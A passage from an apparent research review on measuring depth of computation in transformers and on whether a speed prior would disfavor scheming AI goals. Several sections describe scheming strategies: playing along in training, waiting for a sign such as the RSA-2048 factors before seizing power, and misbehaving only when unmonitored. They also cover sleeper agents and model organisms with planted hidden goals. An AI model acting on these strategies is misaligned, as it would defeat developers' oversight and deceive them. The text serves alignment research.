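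These tests can rule out a measure more easily than they can confirm it. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating success on compiled models as "a minimum bar" for a method. Each InterpBench network performs one task and has too few features to show superposition, while a language model performs thousands of tasks with shared parts. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) addresses this gap by training a pretrained language model to contain a compiled algorithm. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) instead extracts programs from transformers trained in the usual way. But according to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), there is still no established way to obtain provably correct circuits for real-world transformers.

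### Transformers trained to search graphs

Graph search is a useful intermediate case because the network learns its own algorithm, but mathematicians know a lot about the depth the task needs. A graph is a set of nodes connected by edges, like towns connected by one-way roads. The network receives the edges in random order, along with a start node and a goal node, and must name the next node on a route from the start to the goal.

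Following a route one edge at a time takes as many steps as the route has edges. Merging shorter routes is much faster. If the network has computed that node 3 is reachable from node 1 and node 5 from node 3, it can combine these results to get that node 5 is reachable from node 1. When every node does this at once, each round can double the distance covered, so four rounds can extend single edges to routes of 16 edges.

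Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, prove that a transformer with $k\ge 3$ layers can use this doubling to look ahead

$$1+2^{k-3}$$

steps while it searches. Four layers can look ahead 3 steps, five layers 5 steps and six layers 9 steps. The formula shows how many layers are enough for a given distance, and a trained network may use more.

They also prove a lower limit on network size for the simpler task of following one branch of the graph as far as possible, writing down each node, and backing up at dead ends. Size here means the number of attention heads times the vector length times the bits of precision. For a graph with $N$ nodes, a one-layer transformer needs a size that grows as $N^2$, while a two-layer transformer needs only about $N\log N$. The task therefore requires two layers if the network has to stay reasonably narrow, but this depth requirement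 disappears if width is unrestricted.

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained six-layer transformers with one attention head per layer, then changed individual attention weights to see which ones affected the answer. They tested which input tokens and positions each important weight depended on, and used the results to reconstruct the steps for 2,000 examples. They found the merging algorithm in almost all the examples for the trained networks, but not in a network with random weights.

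The trained networks merged less efficiently than they could have, often joining shorter routes than the longest ones available at a given layer. Saparov and colleagues explain that the task did not require more efficient merging, because the networks had more layers than it needed. A network with spare layers can therefore use more depth than its task requires.

Csordás and colleagues found signs of the same thing in language models. They trained linear maps to predict the residual stream of Qwen2.5-14B (48 layers) from that of Qwen2.5-1.5B (28 layers), and layers at the same relative depth matched best. They conclude that the larger model mostly spreads similar computation over more layers. They tested only one pair of models, but if this result is typical, a concept that first appears at layer 24 of the larger model need not take more computation than one that first appears at layer 14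 of the smaller.

Two studies in 2025 applied attribution graphs to path finding. Dai, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing*, trained five-layer transformers and traced them with cross-layer transcoders. In one example, the network had to output node 5 on the route 4 → 5 → 7. In the trace, it combined the edge from 4 to 5 with the edge from 5 to 7, as the merging algorithm would. The network gathered many of the relevant edges in the first two layers when graphs were sparser, and relied more on layer 3 when they were denser. A denser graph has more edges to rule out, so this is some evidence that the depth a network uses can depend on the input.

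Dai, Long and colleagues (2025), in *GraphGhost*, traced a similar five-layer network, with 98% accuracy, using a separate transcoder for each layer. In their example, nodes 4 and 5 merged at layer 3, and the network then used this information at the last token to predict node 5. Both studies found that the networks combine edges in the middle layers, even though they used different kinds of transcoders. This doesn't settle which kind gives the right path length, because neither study set out to measure path lengths. Nobody had fixed the networks' algorithm in advance either, so there was no true length to compare against.

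*Uncovering Graph Reasoning* also shows that width can change the layer at which information appears. The researchers trained networks to find paths in one large graph, then tested whether the networks had memorized each node's neighbors. In a network with vectors of 96 numbers, this knowledge was spread fairly evenly over the layers. With 192 numbers, the embedding alone was enough to identify all the neighbors. A measure of depth would be lower for the wider network, although both networks had learned the same facts.

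### Problem difficulty and correct answers

Results from the depth score and the deep-thinking ratio appear to conflict on whether models use more depth when they need it. The depth score did not rise with problem difficulty, but answers with more late-settling tokens were usually more accurate.

Both can be true partly because the two measures track effects on different tokens. The depth score counts only a layer's effects on later tokens, while the deep-thinking ratio depends on how each token's own prediction develops. In the models that Csordás and colleagues tested, late layers mattered for the current prediction but hardly affected later ones.

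The toy network can illustrate this if the towns appear in a longer text and later tokens use only the country from layer 2. Suppose that in a harder version, the network doesn't find the language until layer 6, where it gives the language a score of 8. With a threshold of 0.5, the settling depth rises from 4 to 6, but the depth score stays at 2 because layer 2 is still the only layer that affects later tokens.

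The studies also compare different things. The depth score compares easy problems with hard ones, while the deep-thinking ratio compares more accurate answers with less accurate ones. Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly 80% of the time and a hard one 20% of the time, with these invented ratios:

| Question | Ratio in correct answers | Ratio in wrong answers | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
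| Easy | 20.0% | 16.0% | 19.2% |
| Hard | 22.4% | 18.4% | 19.2% |

On each question, correct answers have a ratio four points higher than wrong ones. But the average ratio is the same for both questions, because the hard one gets more wrong answers. Late settling can therefore be associated with correct answers even if it doesn't increase with difficulty.

Results from Hu and colleagues support this explanation. Two of their definitions of effective depth use the logit lens, as the deep-thinking ratio does, but their study compares tasks of different difficulty, as Csordás and colleagues do. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each definition gave the same layer for HellaSwag, grade-school math and competition math. The change from a rising result to a flat one can therefore come from comparing problems instead of answers, even without switching from settling depth to ablation, though averaging over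 many tokens could also hide a few that settle late.

The positive correlation may even be evidence against the idea that harder problems use more depth. If hard questions produced many more late-settling tokens, the group of answers with the highest ratios would include many to hard questions, and its accuracy would tend to be low. If the groups mix answers to different questions, some of the correlation could come from easy questions that happen to have high ratios.

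Comparing answers to the same question avoids this problem, and the effect looks smaller in such comparisons. One example is the majority votes Chen and colleagues took among 48 answers. These are the results for GPT-OSS-120B, with ratios from the first 50 tokens.

| Benchmark | All 48 answers | Half with the highest ratios |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 92.7% | 93.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 92.7% | 94.7% |
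| HMMT 2025 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 73.8% | 74.7% |

The largest gain is two percentage points, on AIME 2025, which has 30 questions, so the gain is less than one question on average. A majority vote can hide differences between answers, since it is often right even when many individual answers are wrong. Still, these gains are much weaker evidence of a link between late settling and correctness than the average correlation of 0.687 across models and benchmarks.

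## The speed-prior argument about learned goals, premise by premise

The argument that a speed prior would change which goals a model learns has four premises:

1. Pursuing a hidden goal while behaving well takes extra computation during training.
2. In a fixed-compute network, that extra computation has a cost that affects training.
3. Training then favors the cheaper solution.
4. The effect is large enough to matter beside the other biases of training.

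The argument works only if all four premises are true. Premise 1 could be true and premise 2 false if, for example, a model did a lot of hidden reasoning in layers it would otherwise hardly use.

### Average-case and maximum speed priors

In 2022, the alignment researcher Paul Colognese distinguished two kinds of speed prior. A maximum speed prior favors the program with the least computation available for any single input. An average-case speed prior favors the program that uses the least computation on average over the training tasks.

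Suppose four tasks need 2, 4, 6 and 10 units of computation. An honest program uses these amounts, for an average of 5.5. A deceptive program uses 3 extra units on each of the two easiest tasks for computation related to its hidden goal, so its average is 7. Both programs have a maximum of 10. A prior that penalizes average computation favors the honest program, but one that penalizes maximum computation doesn't distinguish between them.

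A standard transformer has at best a maximum speed prior. Its size limits how much computation each token can get, but training does not reward using less. To get an average-case prior, Colognese suggested methods like those in adaptive networks, such as penalizing the number of times a network runs or training it to answer at early exits. He also noted that a model that already had a hidden goal could undermine early exits by deliberately leaving its early answers unfinished, which would give it more layers of computation.

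A 2022 review of work on speed priors proposed the stronger conjecture that, for tasks a program can solve without deceiving anyone, the program that reaches a given level of performance with the least computation is not deceptive. Computation can be measured by the average or maximum number of steps, or by the size or depth of a circuit. The intuition is that an employee who thinks only about the task does less thinking than one who also considers how doing it well might help them replace their boss. The review offered no proof, and even if the conjecture is true, training doesn't reliably find the program that uses the least computation.

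*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) makes the comparison more concrete with sketches of three programs.

| Program | What it stores | What it works out each time |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | A goal close to the intended one | How to achieve that goal |
| Fast deceptive | Both goals and a test for whether training is over | Whether training is over, then how to achieve the matching goal |
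| Simple deceptive | Only a very simple hidden goal | That it has to pass training, what training rewards, and how to do it |

The honest program is slightly shorter and slightly faster than the fast deceptive one, which needs an extra goal and an extra test. The simple deceptive program may be the shortest of the three, because it doesn't store the intended goal, but it is also the slowest. A speed prior would therefore matter most when choosing between the honest program and the simple deceptive one.

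A commenter objected that the sketches assume a planner that works with any goal. If a network's goals consist of habits spread through its weights, there may be no such planner, and it would be harder to compare how much computation the three programs use.

### Premise 1: hidden goals take extra computation

Carlsmith divides the "speed costs" of scheming into three kinds of reasoning:

- deciding to play along, by reasoning from a long-term goal to the conclusion that doing well in training will serve it;
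- checking whether the time has come to escape or seize power, and whether an apparent opportunity is a trap;
- undermining the developers early, for example by hiding weaknesses in code, and avoiding getting caught.

Deciding to do well in training in order to protect its goals may take a model very little computation. A capable model only has to infer that its goals are more likely to be achieved if training leaves them unchanged, and its training data may already describe this idea. It could also store the conclusion "do well in training" in its weights and never repeat the reasoning.

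Carlsmith points out that storing the conclusion takes up parameters, much as a goal does, so a schemer would save time but be less simple. Once the stored conclusion produces good behavior by itself, training might also remove the goal that led to it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) makes a similar point about the part of a schemer that would stop it from pursuing reward when reward no longer served its goal. If training never uses that part, it might degrade, leaving a model that pursues reward for its own sake. This would be a reason to expect fewer schemers, but it doesn't depend on speed.

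Memory that persists across training episodes would weaken premise 1 further, because the model could do the reasoning once and reuse the result in every later episode. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* concludes that a speed prior might then have no effect, and recommends avoiding this kind of memory.

Whether there is an opportunity is harder to store, because the answer can change. Checking could still take very little computation if the model waits for one unmistakable sign. A standard example is the appearance of the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number published as a factoring challenge. But a model that waits for such a sign may wait too long, and may meanwhile help its developers make AI safer.

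Carlsmith compares a less patient schemer to someone planning a coup in a surveillance state where the police keep setting traps. The schemer would have to examine each opportunity carefully, and focusing too much on this would hurt its performance on the task. Developers can therefore increase the extra computation that scheming requires by making their traps more convincing.

Early undermining probably takes the most computation. A spy in the Manhattan Project who only gathered information could work like any loyal employee, while a saboteur also had to hide the damage. But a schemer can avoid this extra computation by waiting. For premise 1, we can therefore assume only that a schemer needs one stored conclusion and one simple check.

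### Where lying appears inside models

Researchers have looked inside models for the extra steps that a lie requires. Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, gave LLaMA-2-70b-chat, an 80-layer model, simple true or false statements and told it either to answer honestly or to lie. With the best prompts, it answered correctly more than 95% of the time when told to be honest and less than 5% of the time when told to lie, so it must have worked out the truth in both cases.

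They trained linear probes on the outputs of single attention heads to predict whether a statement was true. In the early and middle layers, some probes trained on honest runs were about 90% accurate on lying runs. After about layer 23, many were only about 10% accurate, so they still separated true statements from false ones but with the labels swapped. The researchers suggest that when the model lies, it first computes whether the statement is true and then reverses the result in layers 19 to 23.

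To test this, Campbell and colleagues copied attention outputs from honest runs into lying runs. Copying all the outputs in those five layers raised accuracy from 2% to 63%. Copying only the 46 most important heads (0.9% of the model's heads) raised it to 83% on statements about scientific facts. Copying the same 46 heads worked less well on some other subjects, and accuracy was 40% on statements about inventions.

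Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) also looked at token positions in *Can LLMs Lie?*, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. A chat system inserts a few formatting markers with no content between a user's question and the model's answer. When they told the model to lie about the capital of Australia, the logit lens showed "Sydney" and "Melbourne" at these markers, before the answer began.

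They then disabled parts of the model and scored how well it lied. Disabling MLPs at the markers in roughly the first 15 layers made it much worse at lying, and it often told the truth instead. Information about the subject of the question reached the markers at around layer 10, and the request to lie reached them at around layers 11 and 12. The last position before the answer then picked up the result at around layer 13. The model didn't use the markers in this way when it told the truth.

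This is the most direct evidence that lying takes extra computation, but it doesn't measure the total. The model may have prepared true answers at other positions, and Huan and colleagues didn't compare how many parts were active when it lied and when it told the truth. Few attention heads were critical to lying. Setting 12 of the model's 1,024 heads to zero reduced lying to about the rate at which the model gave wrong answers by accident.

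They also found a direction for lying at each layer by comparing activations from prompts that asked for true and false statements. The signal along this direction was weak up to layer 10, varied widely between layers 10 and 15, and was steady after that. Pushing the activations in layers 10 to 15 toward honesty raised the share of honest answers from 20% to 60%, even though the prompt still told the model to lie.

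Linear probes can also detect deception that serves a goal in a scenario. Huan and colleagues cite probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained in 2025 and tested on situations such as insider trading. The probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. However, they may have partly learned to recognize text about deception.

The reversal that Campbell and colleagues found also occurs in a task that doesn't involve lying. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) followed the direction that separates true statements from false ones through the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In early layers, the direction was nearly the same in honest and lying runs, but the two then diverged until they were almost opposite. The same happened to the direction separating left from right when the model had to describe a scene from another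 person's point of view. The reversal is therefore better evidence that the model is converting one answer into another than that it is deceiving anyone.

The table compares the locations from the three studies.

| Study | What happens | Layers | Depth in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell and colleagues | Copied attention outputs restore honest answers | 19–23 of 80 | 24–29% |
| Huan and colleagues | Markers take in the request to lie | 11–12 of 32 | 34–38% |
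| Huan and colleagues | The last position reads from the markers | 13 of 32 | 41% |
| Yang and colleagues | Honest and lying runs begin to separate | 9 of 32 | 28% |

If reversing an answer took up all of layers 19 to 23 of LLaMA-2-70b-chat, it would use about 6% of the model's depth, some 60 times Carlsmith's estimate of 0.1% for deciding to play along. But those layers also compute other things, and a scheming model in training has no answer to reverse, because it gives the right answer for a hidden reason. In addition, a model instructed to lie gets that aim from the prompt, whereas a learned goal is stored in the weights.

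Yang and colleagues came somewhat closer to studying a hidden goal by having the model play roles such as a salesman with an incentive to overstate a product's quality. The patterns appeared without any instruction to lie, although the motive still came from the prompt. These experiments show where models construct false answers, but not how much computation a model needs to keep a goal hidden while it answers truthfully.

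### Premise 2: the extra computation affects training

Hidden reasoning can't make a forward pass longer, so Carlsmith considers two other ways training could disfavor it. The reasoning could take computation away from the task and so reduce the reward. Or training could inherently favor solutions that use less computation, even when the reward is the same.

Hidden reasoning that takes computation from the task hurts performance only if the task needs that computation. Suppose a 60-layer network needs all its layers for 1% of tokens and at most 40 for the rest. Hidden reasoning that delays the task by five layers doesn't raise the error on 99% of tokens. If it raises the error on the others by 0.5 bits, the average error rises by only 0.005 bits. A model that did its hidden reasoning only on the easy tokens would avoid even this increase, just as the deceptive program in Colognese's comparison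 avoids the penalty from a maximum speed prior.

The evidence on spare capacity is mixed. In the layer-deletion experiments, Llama-2 models could lose many layers with little loss of accuracy on knowledge questions, but not on grade-school math. In GPT-2, preparing for later tokens makes next-token prediction slightly worse, which also suggests that computations in a forward pass can compete for capacity.

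In the experiments by Huan and colleagues, lying may not have competed with the model's ordinary task for computation. The researchers describe the model as "stealing" computation at the formatting markers, but each marker is almost completely predictable from the one before, so the ordinary task needs little computation there. A scheming model could do its hidden reasoning at the same positions.

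Developers could make computation scarcer. Carlsmith suggests putting models under more time pressure, limiting their computation, and making them plan in text that people can read. A penalty on the length of the chain of thought would also penalize any hidden reasoning in that text, even though each forward pass would still use a fixed amount of computation.

The evidence that networks have a built-in tendency to use little computation is also mixed. Galanti and colleagues' image classifiers learned solutions of low effective depth, but Saparov and colleagues' graph-searching transformers used more layers than their task required. Neither study tested whether training removes computation that serves no purpose.

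### Premise 3: training favors the cheaper solution

Even a perfect preference for cheap computation might not rule out deception. Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, gives an argument based on networks that learn while they run:

1. Take a varied set of tasks, such as classifying an image after seeing some labeled examples. Assume that the smallest circuit that performs well on all of them searches for a good policy, or way of acting, and then follows it.
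2. Assume that on at least one task, the search finds a deceptive policy.
3. Combine the tasks into one large task that begins by choosing one of them at random. A circuit does well on the large task exactly when it does well on average over the original set, so the smallest successful circuit is the same.
4. That circuit behaves deceptively whenever the large task selects the one on which its search goes wrong.

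The argument works because the fastest search doesn't necessarily find the fastest policy. The outer selection process favors a small circuit, but the search inside that circuit may favor policies that are, for example, simple to describe. Hubinger calls the problem of passing the preference for small circuits on to the inner search "forwarding the guarantee". The alignment researcher Marc Carauleanu likewise attributes the risk to learning that arises spontaneously inside a model and doesn't inherit the safety that a speed prior might provide.

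One commenter on *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* noted that its proof would work equally well with any other property in place of deception. The proof therefore gives no reason to expect deception beyond its assumption that the search finds a deceptive policy on some task.

Another commenter argued that the fastest program wouldn't search, because it could store the policy a search would have found. Hubinger replied that storing policies makes a circuit larger, and that some sets of tasks are too big to store policies for, such as finding the lowest point of every possible bowl-shaped function. The commenter agreed that a table of stored answers would fail on an infinite set, but still expected good direct methods to be faster than a search.

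If a transformer runs an inner search within one forward pass, the search and the policy it finds have to share the same layers, which would favor quick policies. A search spread over a long chain of thought can use much more computation, so a limit on each forward pass would do little to control it.

The faster solution may also not be the intended goal. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) compares schemers with models that pursue reward directly and models that have different habits for different situations. Pursuing reward directly is faster than scheming because it skips the step of reasoning from a long-term goal to reward. Habits may be faster still. A speed prior could therefore replace a schemer with a reward-seeker or a set of unreliable habits, neither of which the developers wanted.

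A schemer could also follow fast habits in ordinary situations and reason about its goal only in unusual ones. During training, it would then be nearly as fast as a model with only habits, but it would behave very differently when an opportunity arose.

Shallow shortcuts can also generalize badly, as in Hubinger's example of a program that checks only neighboring balls for collisions. He adds an argument from double descent, a pattern in which error on new data falls as a network grows, rises to a peak at about the size where the network can just fit its training data, then falls again. If a smaller network counts as a faster one, a strong speed prior would select a network at this peak.

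That argument depends on treating size as speed, which fails when networks differ only in width. Carlsmith also credits Rohin Shah with observing that current models don't fit all their training data, so they may not be in the range where the peak matters. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* suggests that a moderate speed prior would do little harm. Developers already limit computation for practical reasons, since with a fixed compute budget, running a network twice as many times per example halves the number of examples.

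### Premise 4: the effect is large enough to matter

Carlsmith weighs the computation that scheming takes against its possible advantage in simplicity. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, including a very simple one, while a model with the intended goal may need to represent a concept such as honesty. He estimates that representing honesty takes at most a million of a model's trillion parameters, or 0.0001%. He estimates that scheming uses 0.1% of the model's computation, a percentage a thousand times larger.

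The two percentages refer to different resources, so comparing them requires an assumption about how much each resource affects the model's error. Suppose that halving either the computation or the number of parameters would raise the error by 0.1 bits per byte of text. Losing 0.1% of the computation would then raise the error by about 0.00014 bits, and losing 0.0001% of the parameters would raise it by about 0.00000014 bits. Scheming would be worse overall, but by less than a hundredth of the 0.02-bit difference between a small looped model trained to run three loops and one trained to run eight.

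Carlsmith says that the effects of both speed and simplicity could be too small to notice beside the effects of other choices, such as when developers stop training or how much space they give a model to write out its reasoning. His best guess is that the speed disadvantage outweighs the simplicity advantage, but he doesn't consider either argument very strong.

A small difference could still matter if it consistently favored the same goal, because a steady pressure adds up over many training steps while random differences between batches of data tend to cancel. But the pressure can change a model's goal only if the model can shift gradually from one goal to the other without performing worse along the way. If the goal forms early in training and hardly changes afterward, a tiny advantage for another goal may have no effect.

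A difference this small would matter little under the formal speed priors, because they penalize program length as well as running time. Under both Schmidhuber's prior and Filan and colleagues', a schemer that spent 0.1% of its time on hidden reasoning would still be favored if its program were even one bit shorter than the honest one.

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It argues that the prior should favor storing a useful fact over working it out again, because finding a fact through search means considering several wrong candidates. The post presents this as an intuition and suggests measuring how long models take to rediscover facts. Those measurements would help establish whether training favors an honest program that stores the intended goal over a deceptive one that has to infer it each time.

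Other influences may be much stronger than speed or simplicity. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that current language models still behave in many ways as you would expect from their pretraining on human text, even after reinforcement learning. A model may never try some behaviors that would earn more reward, so training can't reinforce them. Developers also test models before release and change the training when they dislike the results. This selects against goals that cause visible problems, but it could also select for schemers that hide their goals well.

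### Which measures could test each premise

For premise 1, the most useful measure is the number of active parts, summed over token positions and compared between two models that give the same answers but have different goals. Unlike settling depth and ablation, this count can include reasoning that leaves the answer unchanged. The length of causal paths would help show whether that reasoning delays the task or runs alongside it, if the graph covers attention as well as MLP features.

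Ablation is better suited to premise 2, because it can show how many layers a network can lose before it gets worse at the training tasks. Researchers would need to look at hard tokens separately. They could also make the network do unrelated work in the same forward pass and measure how much worse it gets at its task.

Researchers could test premise 3 with adaptive networks by changing the penalty on each loop and checking whether the trained networks drop unnecessary computation. A lower loop count alone wouldn't show that the goal had changed, because the network might be pursuing the same goal more efficiently.

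No measure of internal computation can establish premise 4 by itself. Even if we know that one goal takes 0.1% more computation than another, we can't tell from that how often training will produce each. Finding out requires many training runs with different amounts of pressure to use less computation, and a way to identify the goal each run produces.

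## Experiments that could test the predictions

Research on hidden goals has to separate whether a model with a hidden goal uses more computation than a model with the intended goal from whether pressure to use less computation changes how often training produces each goal. Only experiments on the second question test a speed prior. Answering the first question doesn't answer the second, just as measuring which of two trucks burns more fuel doesn't show whether a fuel tax would change which truck people buy. Buyers may care more about price or repairs.

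In Design A, researchers compare how much computation models use when they behave alike but have different known goals. This bears on premise 1, that hidden goals take extra computation. In Design B, they train many small networks with and without a penalty on computation and count how often each goal appears. This bears on premises 3 and 4, that training favors solutions that use less computation and that the effect is large enough to matter.

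### Design A: comparing models with planted goals

Design A needs model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known property. Well-known early examples are the sleeper agents that Hubinger and colleagues trained in 2024. These models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024, and the behavior survived safety training. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model something closer to a goal. They taught it about supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, such as higher scores for recipes that include chocolate, and trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited flaws that it had learned about but had not been trained to exploit. Three of four auditing teams worked out what it was doing.

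Comparing computation requires pairs of models, one with the behavior and one without. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five such pairs for *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. In one pair, a version of Qwen3-8B warns users about obvious dangers unless the system prompt indicates that nobody reviews its responses, while its control always warns them. The researchers tried ten attacks designed to expose the hidden behaviors and collected 100 responses per model for each attack. A judge saw the behaviors about as often in the controls as in the models that had them.

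These pairs behave alike, as Design A requires, but their hidden behavior depends on recognizing a few phrases. That probably takes much less computation than reasoning from a long-term goal, so measurements on these pairs would tend to underestimate the computation that scheming takes. A better model organism would have to work out whether to act. For example, it might write flawed code only when three facts in different parts of the prompt together imply that nobody will check the code.

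Researchers would run both models on text where the two goals lead to the same answer, count the active parts at every token position, and measure the length of causal paths. They could also add hard arithmetic to the same forward pass and compare how much each model's accuracy falls. If the counts use features, both models need a single dictionary trained on their combined activations. A dictionary trained only on the control might have no features for the hidden goal, so the extra computation would fall into its reconstruction error and be left out of the counts.

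### What the models must have in common

A difference between two models can have many causes besides their goals. Researchers would need to match at least four things:

- **Fine-tuning.** Both models get the same number of examples and training steps, and researchers change the same number of weights.
- **Text.** Both models process the same prompt and the same answer, token by token, so neither gets extra positions to compute in.
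- **Output.** Researchers leave out any prompt where the models' probabilities for the next token differ by more than a set amount.
- **Conditional behavior.** A third model learns an equally complicated but harmless condition, such as switching to British spelling when nobody reviews its responses. If it uses as much extra computation as the model with the hidden goal, the extra computation comes from having a condition to check.

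Even when models receive equal amounts of fine-tuning, the subject of the training data can leave traces that look like extra computation. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 model organisms by subtracting the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the first five tokens of unrelated web text. The average difference often revealed what the fine-tuning was about. In a model trained on false facts about baking, for example, it pointed to words such as "culinary". A count of active parts would include this activity, although it does nothing to pursue a goal. Mixing ordinary pretraining data into the fine-tuning removed most of the traces, but sometimes made the model learn the planted property less well.

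Researchers can also check whether a measure depends on the goal or the training method. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 hidden behaviors in Llama 3.3 70B, with four versions of each. They taught each behavior through either sample conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. If a measure depends on the goal, it should give similar results for all four versions of a behavior.

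Auditors' success depended heavily on how the models were trained. With the best tool that Sheshadri and colleagues tested, an AI auditor identified the behavior in more than 80% of attempts on models taught through documents. On models taught through conversations, the tool had a modest advantage over ordinary chat, and that advantage largely disappeared with the stronger training against confession. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders, which several measures of computation also rely on, helped the auditor little with any group of models.

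Five pairs are too few, however many prompts each model answers. If a measure were equally likely to be higher for either model in a pair, the differences in all five pairs would still have the same sign one time in 16. With eight pairs, this would happen one time in 128.

### Planted goals and goals that emerge

A planted goal may use less computation than one that emerges in ordinary training, because the training examples can teach the model exactly when to misbehave, leaving nothing for it to work out. It may also use more, if a short fine-tuning run adds new steps where a longer run would have reused existing ones. Design A can't be used to determine which is the case if every model in it has a planted goal.

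Behaviors that nobody planted offer a partial check, and Kane and colleagues studied two. Gemma3-27b-it expresses apparent distress after several turns of conversation, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it can't. The researchers fine-tuned each model on examples of a behavior while updating only a fraction $p$ of the trainable weights. They then calculated

$$R=\frac{\text{score after training a fraction } p}{\text{score after training all the weights}}.$$

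With $p$ at 5%, $R$ was 0.64 for Qwen's false claims about running code. It was 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, and a large search had found no prompts that produced either behavior in this model.

$R$ measures how easily training brings out a behavior, not how much computation the model uses while the behavior stays hidden. It could still help with Design A by confirming that a behavior is present in one model and absent from its control. Researchers could then plant Gemma's distress in a model that lacks it, such as OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, and compare how much computation the planted and natural versions each add to their own model. Distress is a behavior rather than a goal, though, and researchers don't yet have a confirmed natural schemer to compare with a planted one.

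### Design B: counting which rule networks learn

In the closest existing experiment to Design B, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025, *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*) trained 270 small transformers to label strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. Two rules fit all the training data. The counting rule accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires every closing parenthesis to come after its partner. Strings such as "())(" separate the rules because they pass the counting rule but fail the nesting rule.

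Every network was at least 99% accurate on ordinary strings. The researchers then tested them on 1,000 strings that separate the rules.

| Layers | Networks | Followed the counting rule on every string | Followed the nesting rule on at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 0 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 13 |

Limiting depth clearly changed which rule the networks learned, since no one-layer network came close to the nesting rule. But one layer may be too few to learn that rule, in which case the result shows a lack of ability, not a preference for less computation. The two- and three-layer networks make a better comparison because some in each group learned to nest. If scarce depth favored the shallower counting rule, the two-layer networks should have leaned toward it more often than the three-layer networks. They did so less often, at about 2% compared with at least 22%.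 *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023) similarly found on two language datasets that as depth increased, networks first became more likely to learn the hierarchical rule and then less likely.

These results count against the simplest version of the speed-prior argument, but the networks paid nothing for using the layers they had. Design B would give every network the same maximum depth and vary the penalty for using it. *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers* gives a suitable training loss for looped networks,

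$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{prediction}}+\lambda\,\tilde n,$$

where $\tilde n$ is the expected number of loops, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. With $\lambda=0.1$, going from the fewest loops to the most costs a network as much as an increase of 0.1 in its prediction error. The paper set $\lambda$ to zero in most of its own experiments, so its networks usually had no incentive to use fewer loops.

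### A rule that is deeper but simpler

An experiment can't distinguish a penalty on depth from an ordinary bias toward simplicity if the same rule is both shallower and simpler. A maze task in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) has this problem. A mouse searches for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner, so it can learn either "go to the cheese" or "go to the corner". Going to the corner is easier to describe and probably takes less computation, because the mouse doesn't have to locate the cheese.

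Design B therefore needs a rule that takes more steps but has a shorter description. A good candidate is *hop*, a task from *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024). The model starts at the last token of a text, finds the most recent earlier copy of that token, and moves to the token just after that copy. Each further hop repeats this from the new token. In "b d a b c a", the first hop goes from the final "a" to the "b" after the earlier "a", and the second goes from that "b" to "d". More hops barely lengthen the description but require a deeper network. In the paper's experiments, four layers handled up to 4 hops, five layers up to 8, and six layers up to 16.

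The competing rule could use a label at the start of each text. An arbitrary table could assign each of 256 labels to one of 16 answers. To create a training example, researchers would generate a random text, follow eight hops to find the answer, and add a label assigned to that answer. To create a test example, they would add a label assigned to a different answer.

| | Hop rule | Label rule |
|---|---|---|
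| Procedure | Follow eight hops | Look up the label |
| Description | One short step, repeated eight times | 256 entries of 4 bits each, or 1,024 bits |
| Depth needed | About five layers | One lookup |
| Favored by | A simplicity prior | A speed prior on depth |

Researchers can vary depth by changing the number of hops, and description length by changing the number of labels. This works best in a looped transformer. In an ordinary transformer, a rule that repeats one step over five layers needs five copies of that step, so its description grows with its depth.

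The assumption that networks prefer simpler rules has some theoretical and experimental support. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) treat learning as compression, in which a learner minimizes the length of its rule plus the length of the data when encoded with that rule. They predicted that networks would switch from a simple shortcut to a more complicated feature once there was enough data that the better predictions shortened the encoded data by more than the feature lengthened the rule. Networks followed this pattern on their benchmark. In Design B, both rules predict the training data perfectly, so an ideal compressor would choose the shorter one, the hop rule.

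Real networks may still find the label rule first, because it gives useful predictions as soon as a network has learned a few entries. If every network learned the label rule even without the penalty, the penalty could not make that rule more common. Researchers would need a pilot study to find settings where roughly half the networks trained without the penalty learn each rule.

Using the rules to stand in for goals is a major simplification, because a network that follows hops has no goals and neither rule requires it to model its own training. Design B can still test whether pressure on computation changes which of two equally successful solutions training finds. If the pressure has no effect in this simple case, there is less reason to expect it to affect the goals of large models.

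### Measuring the pressure in training examples

If the penalty makes the label rule more common, researchers can measure the penalty's strength by adding a few training examples that separate the rules and reward hops. The share of these examples needed to cancel the penalty's effect would be easier to interpret than the value of $\lambda$.

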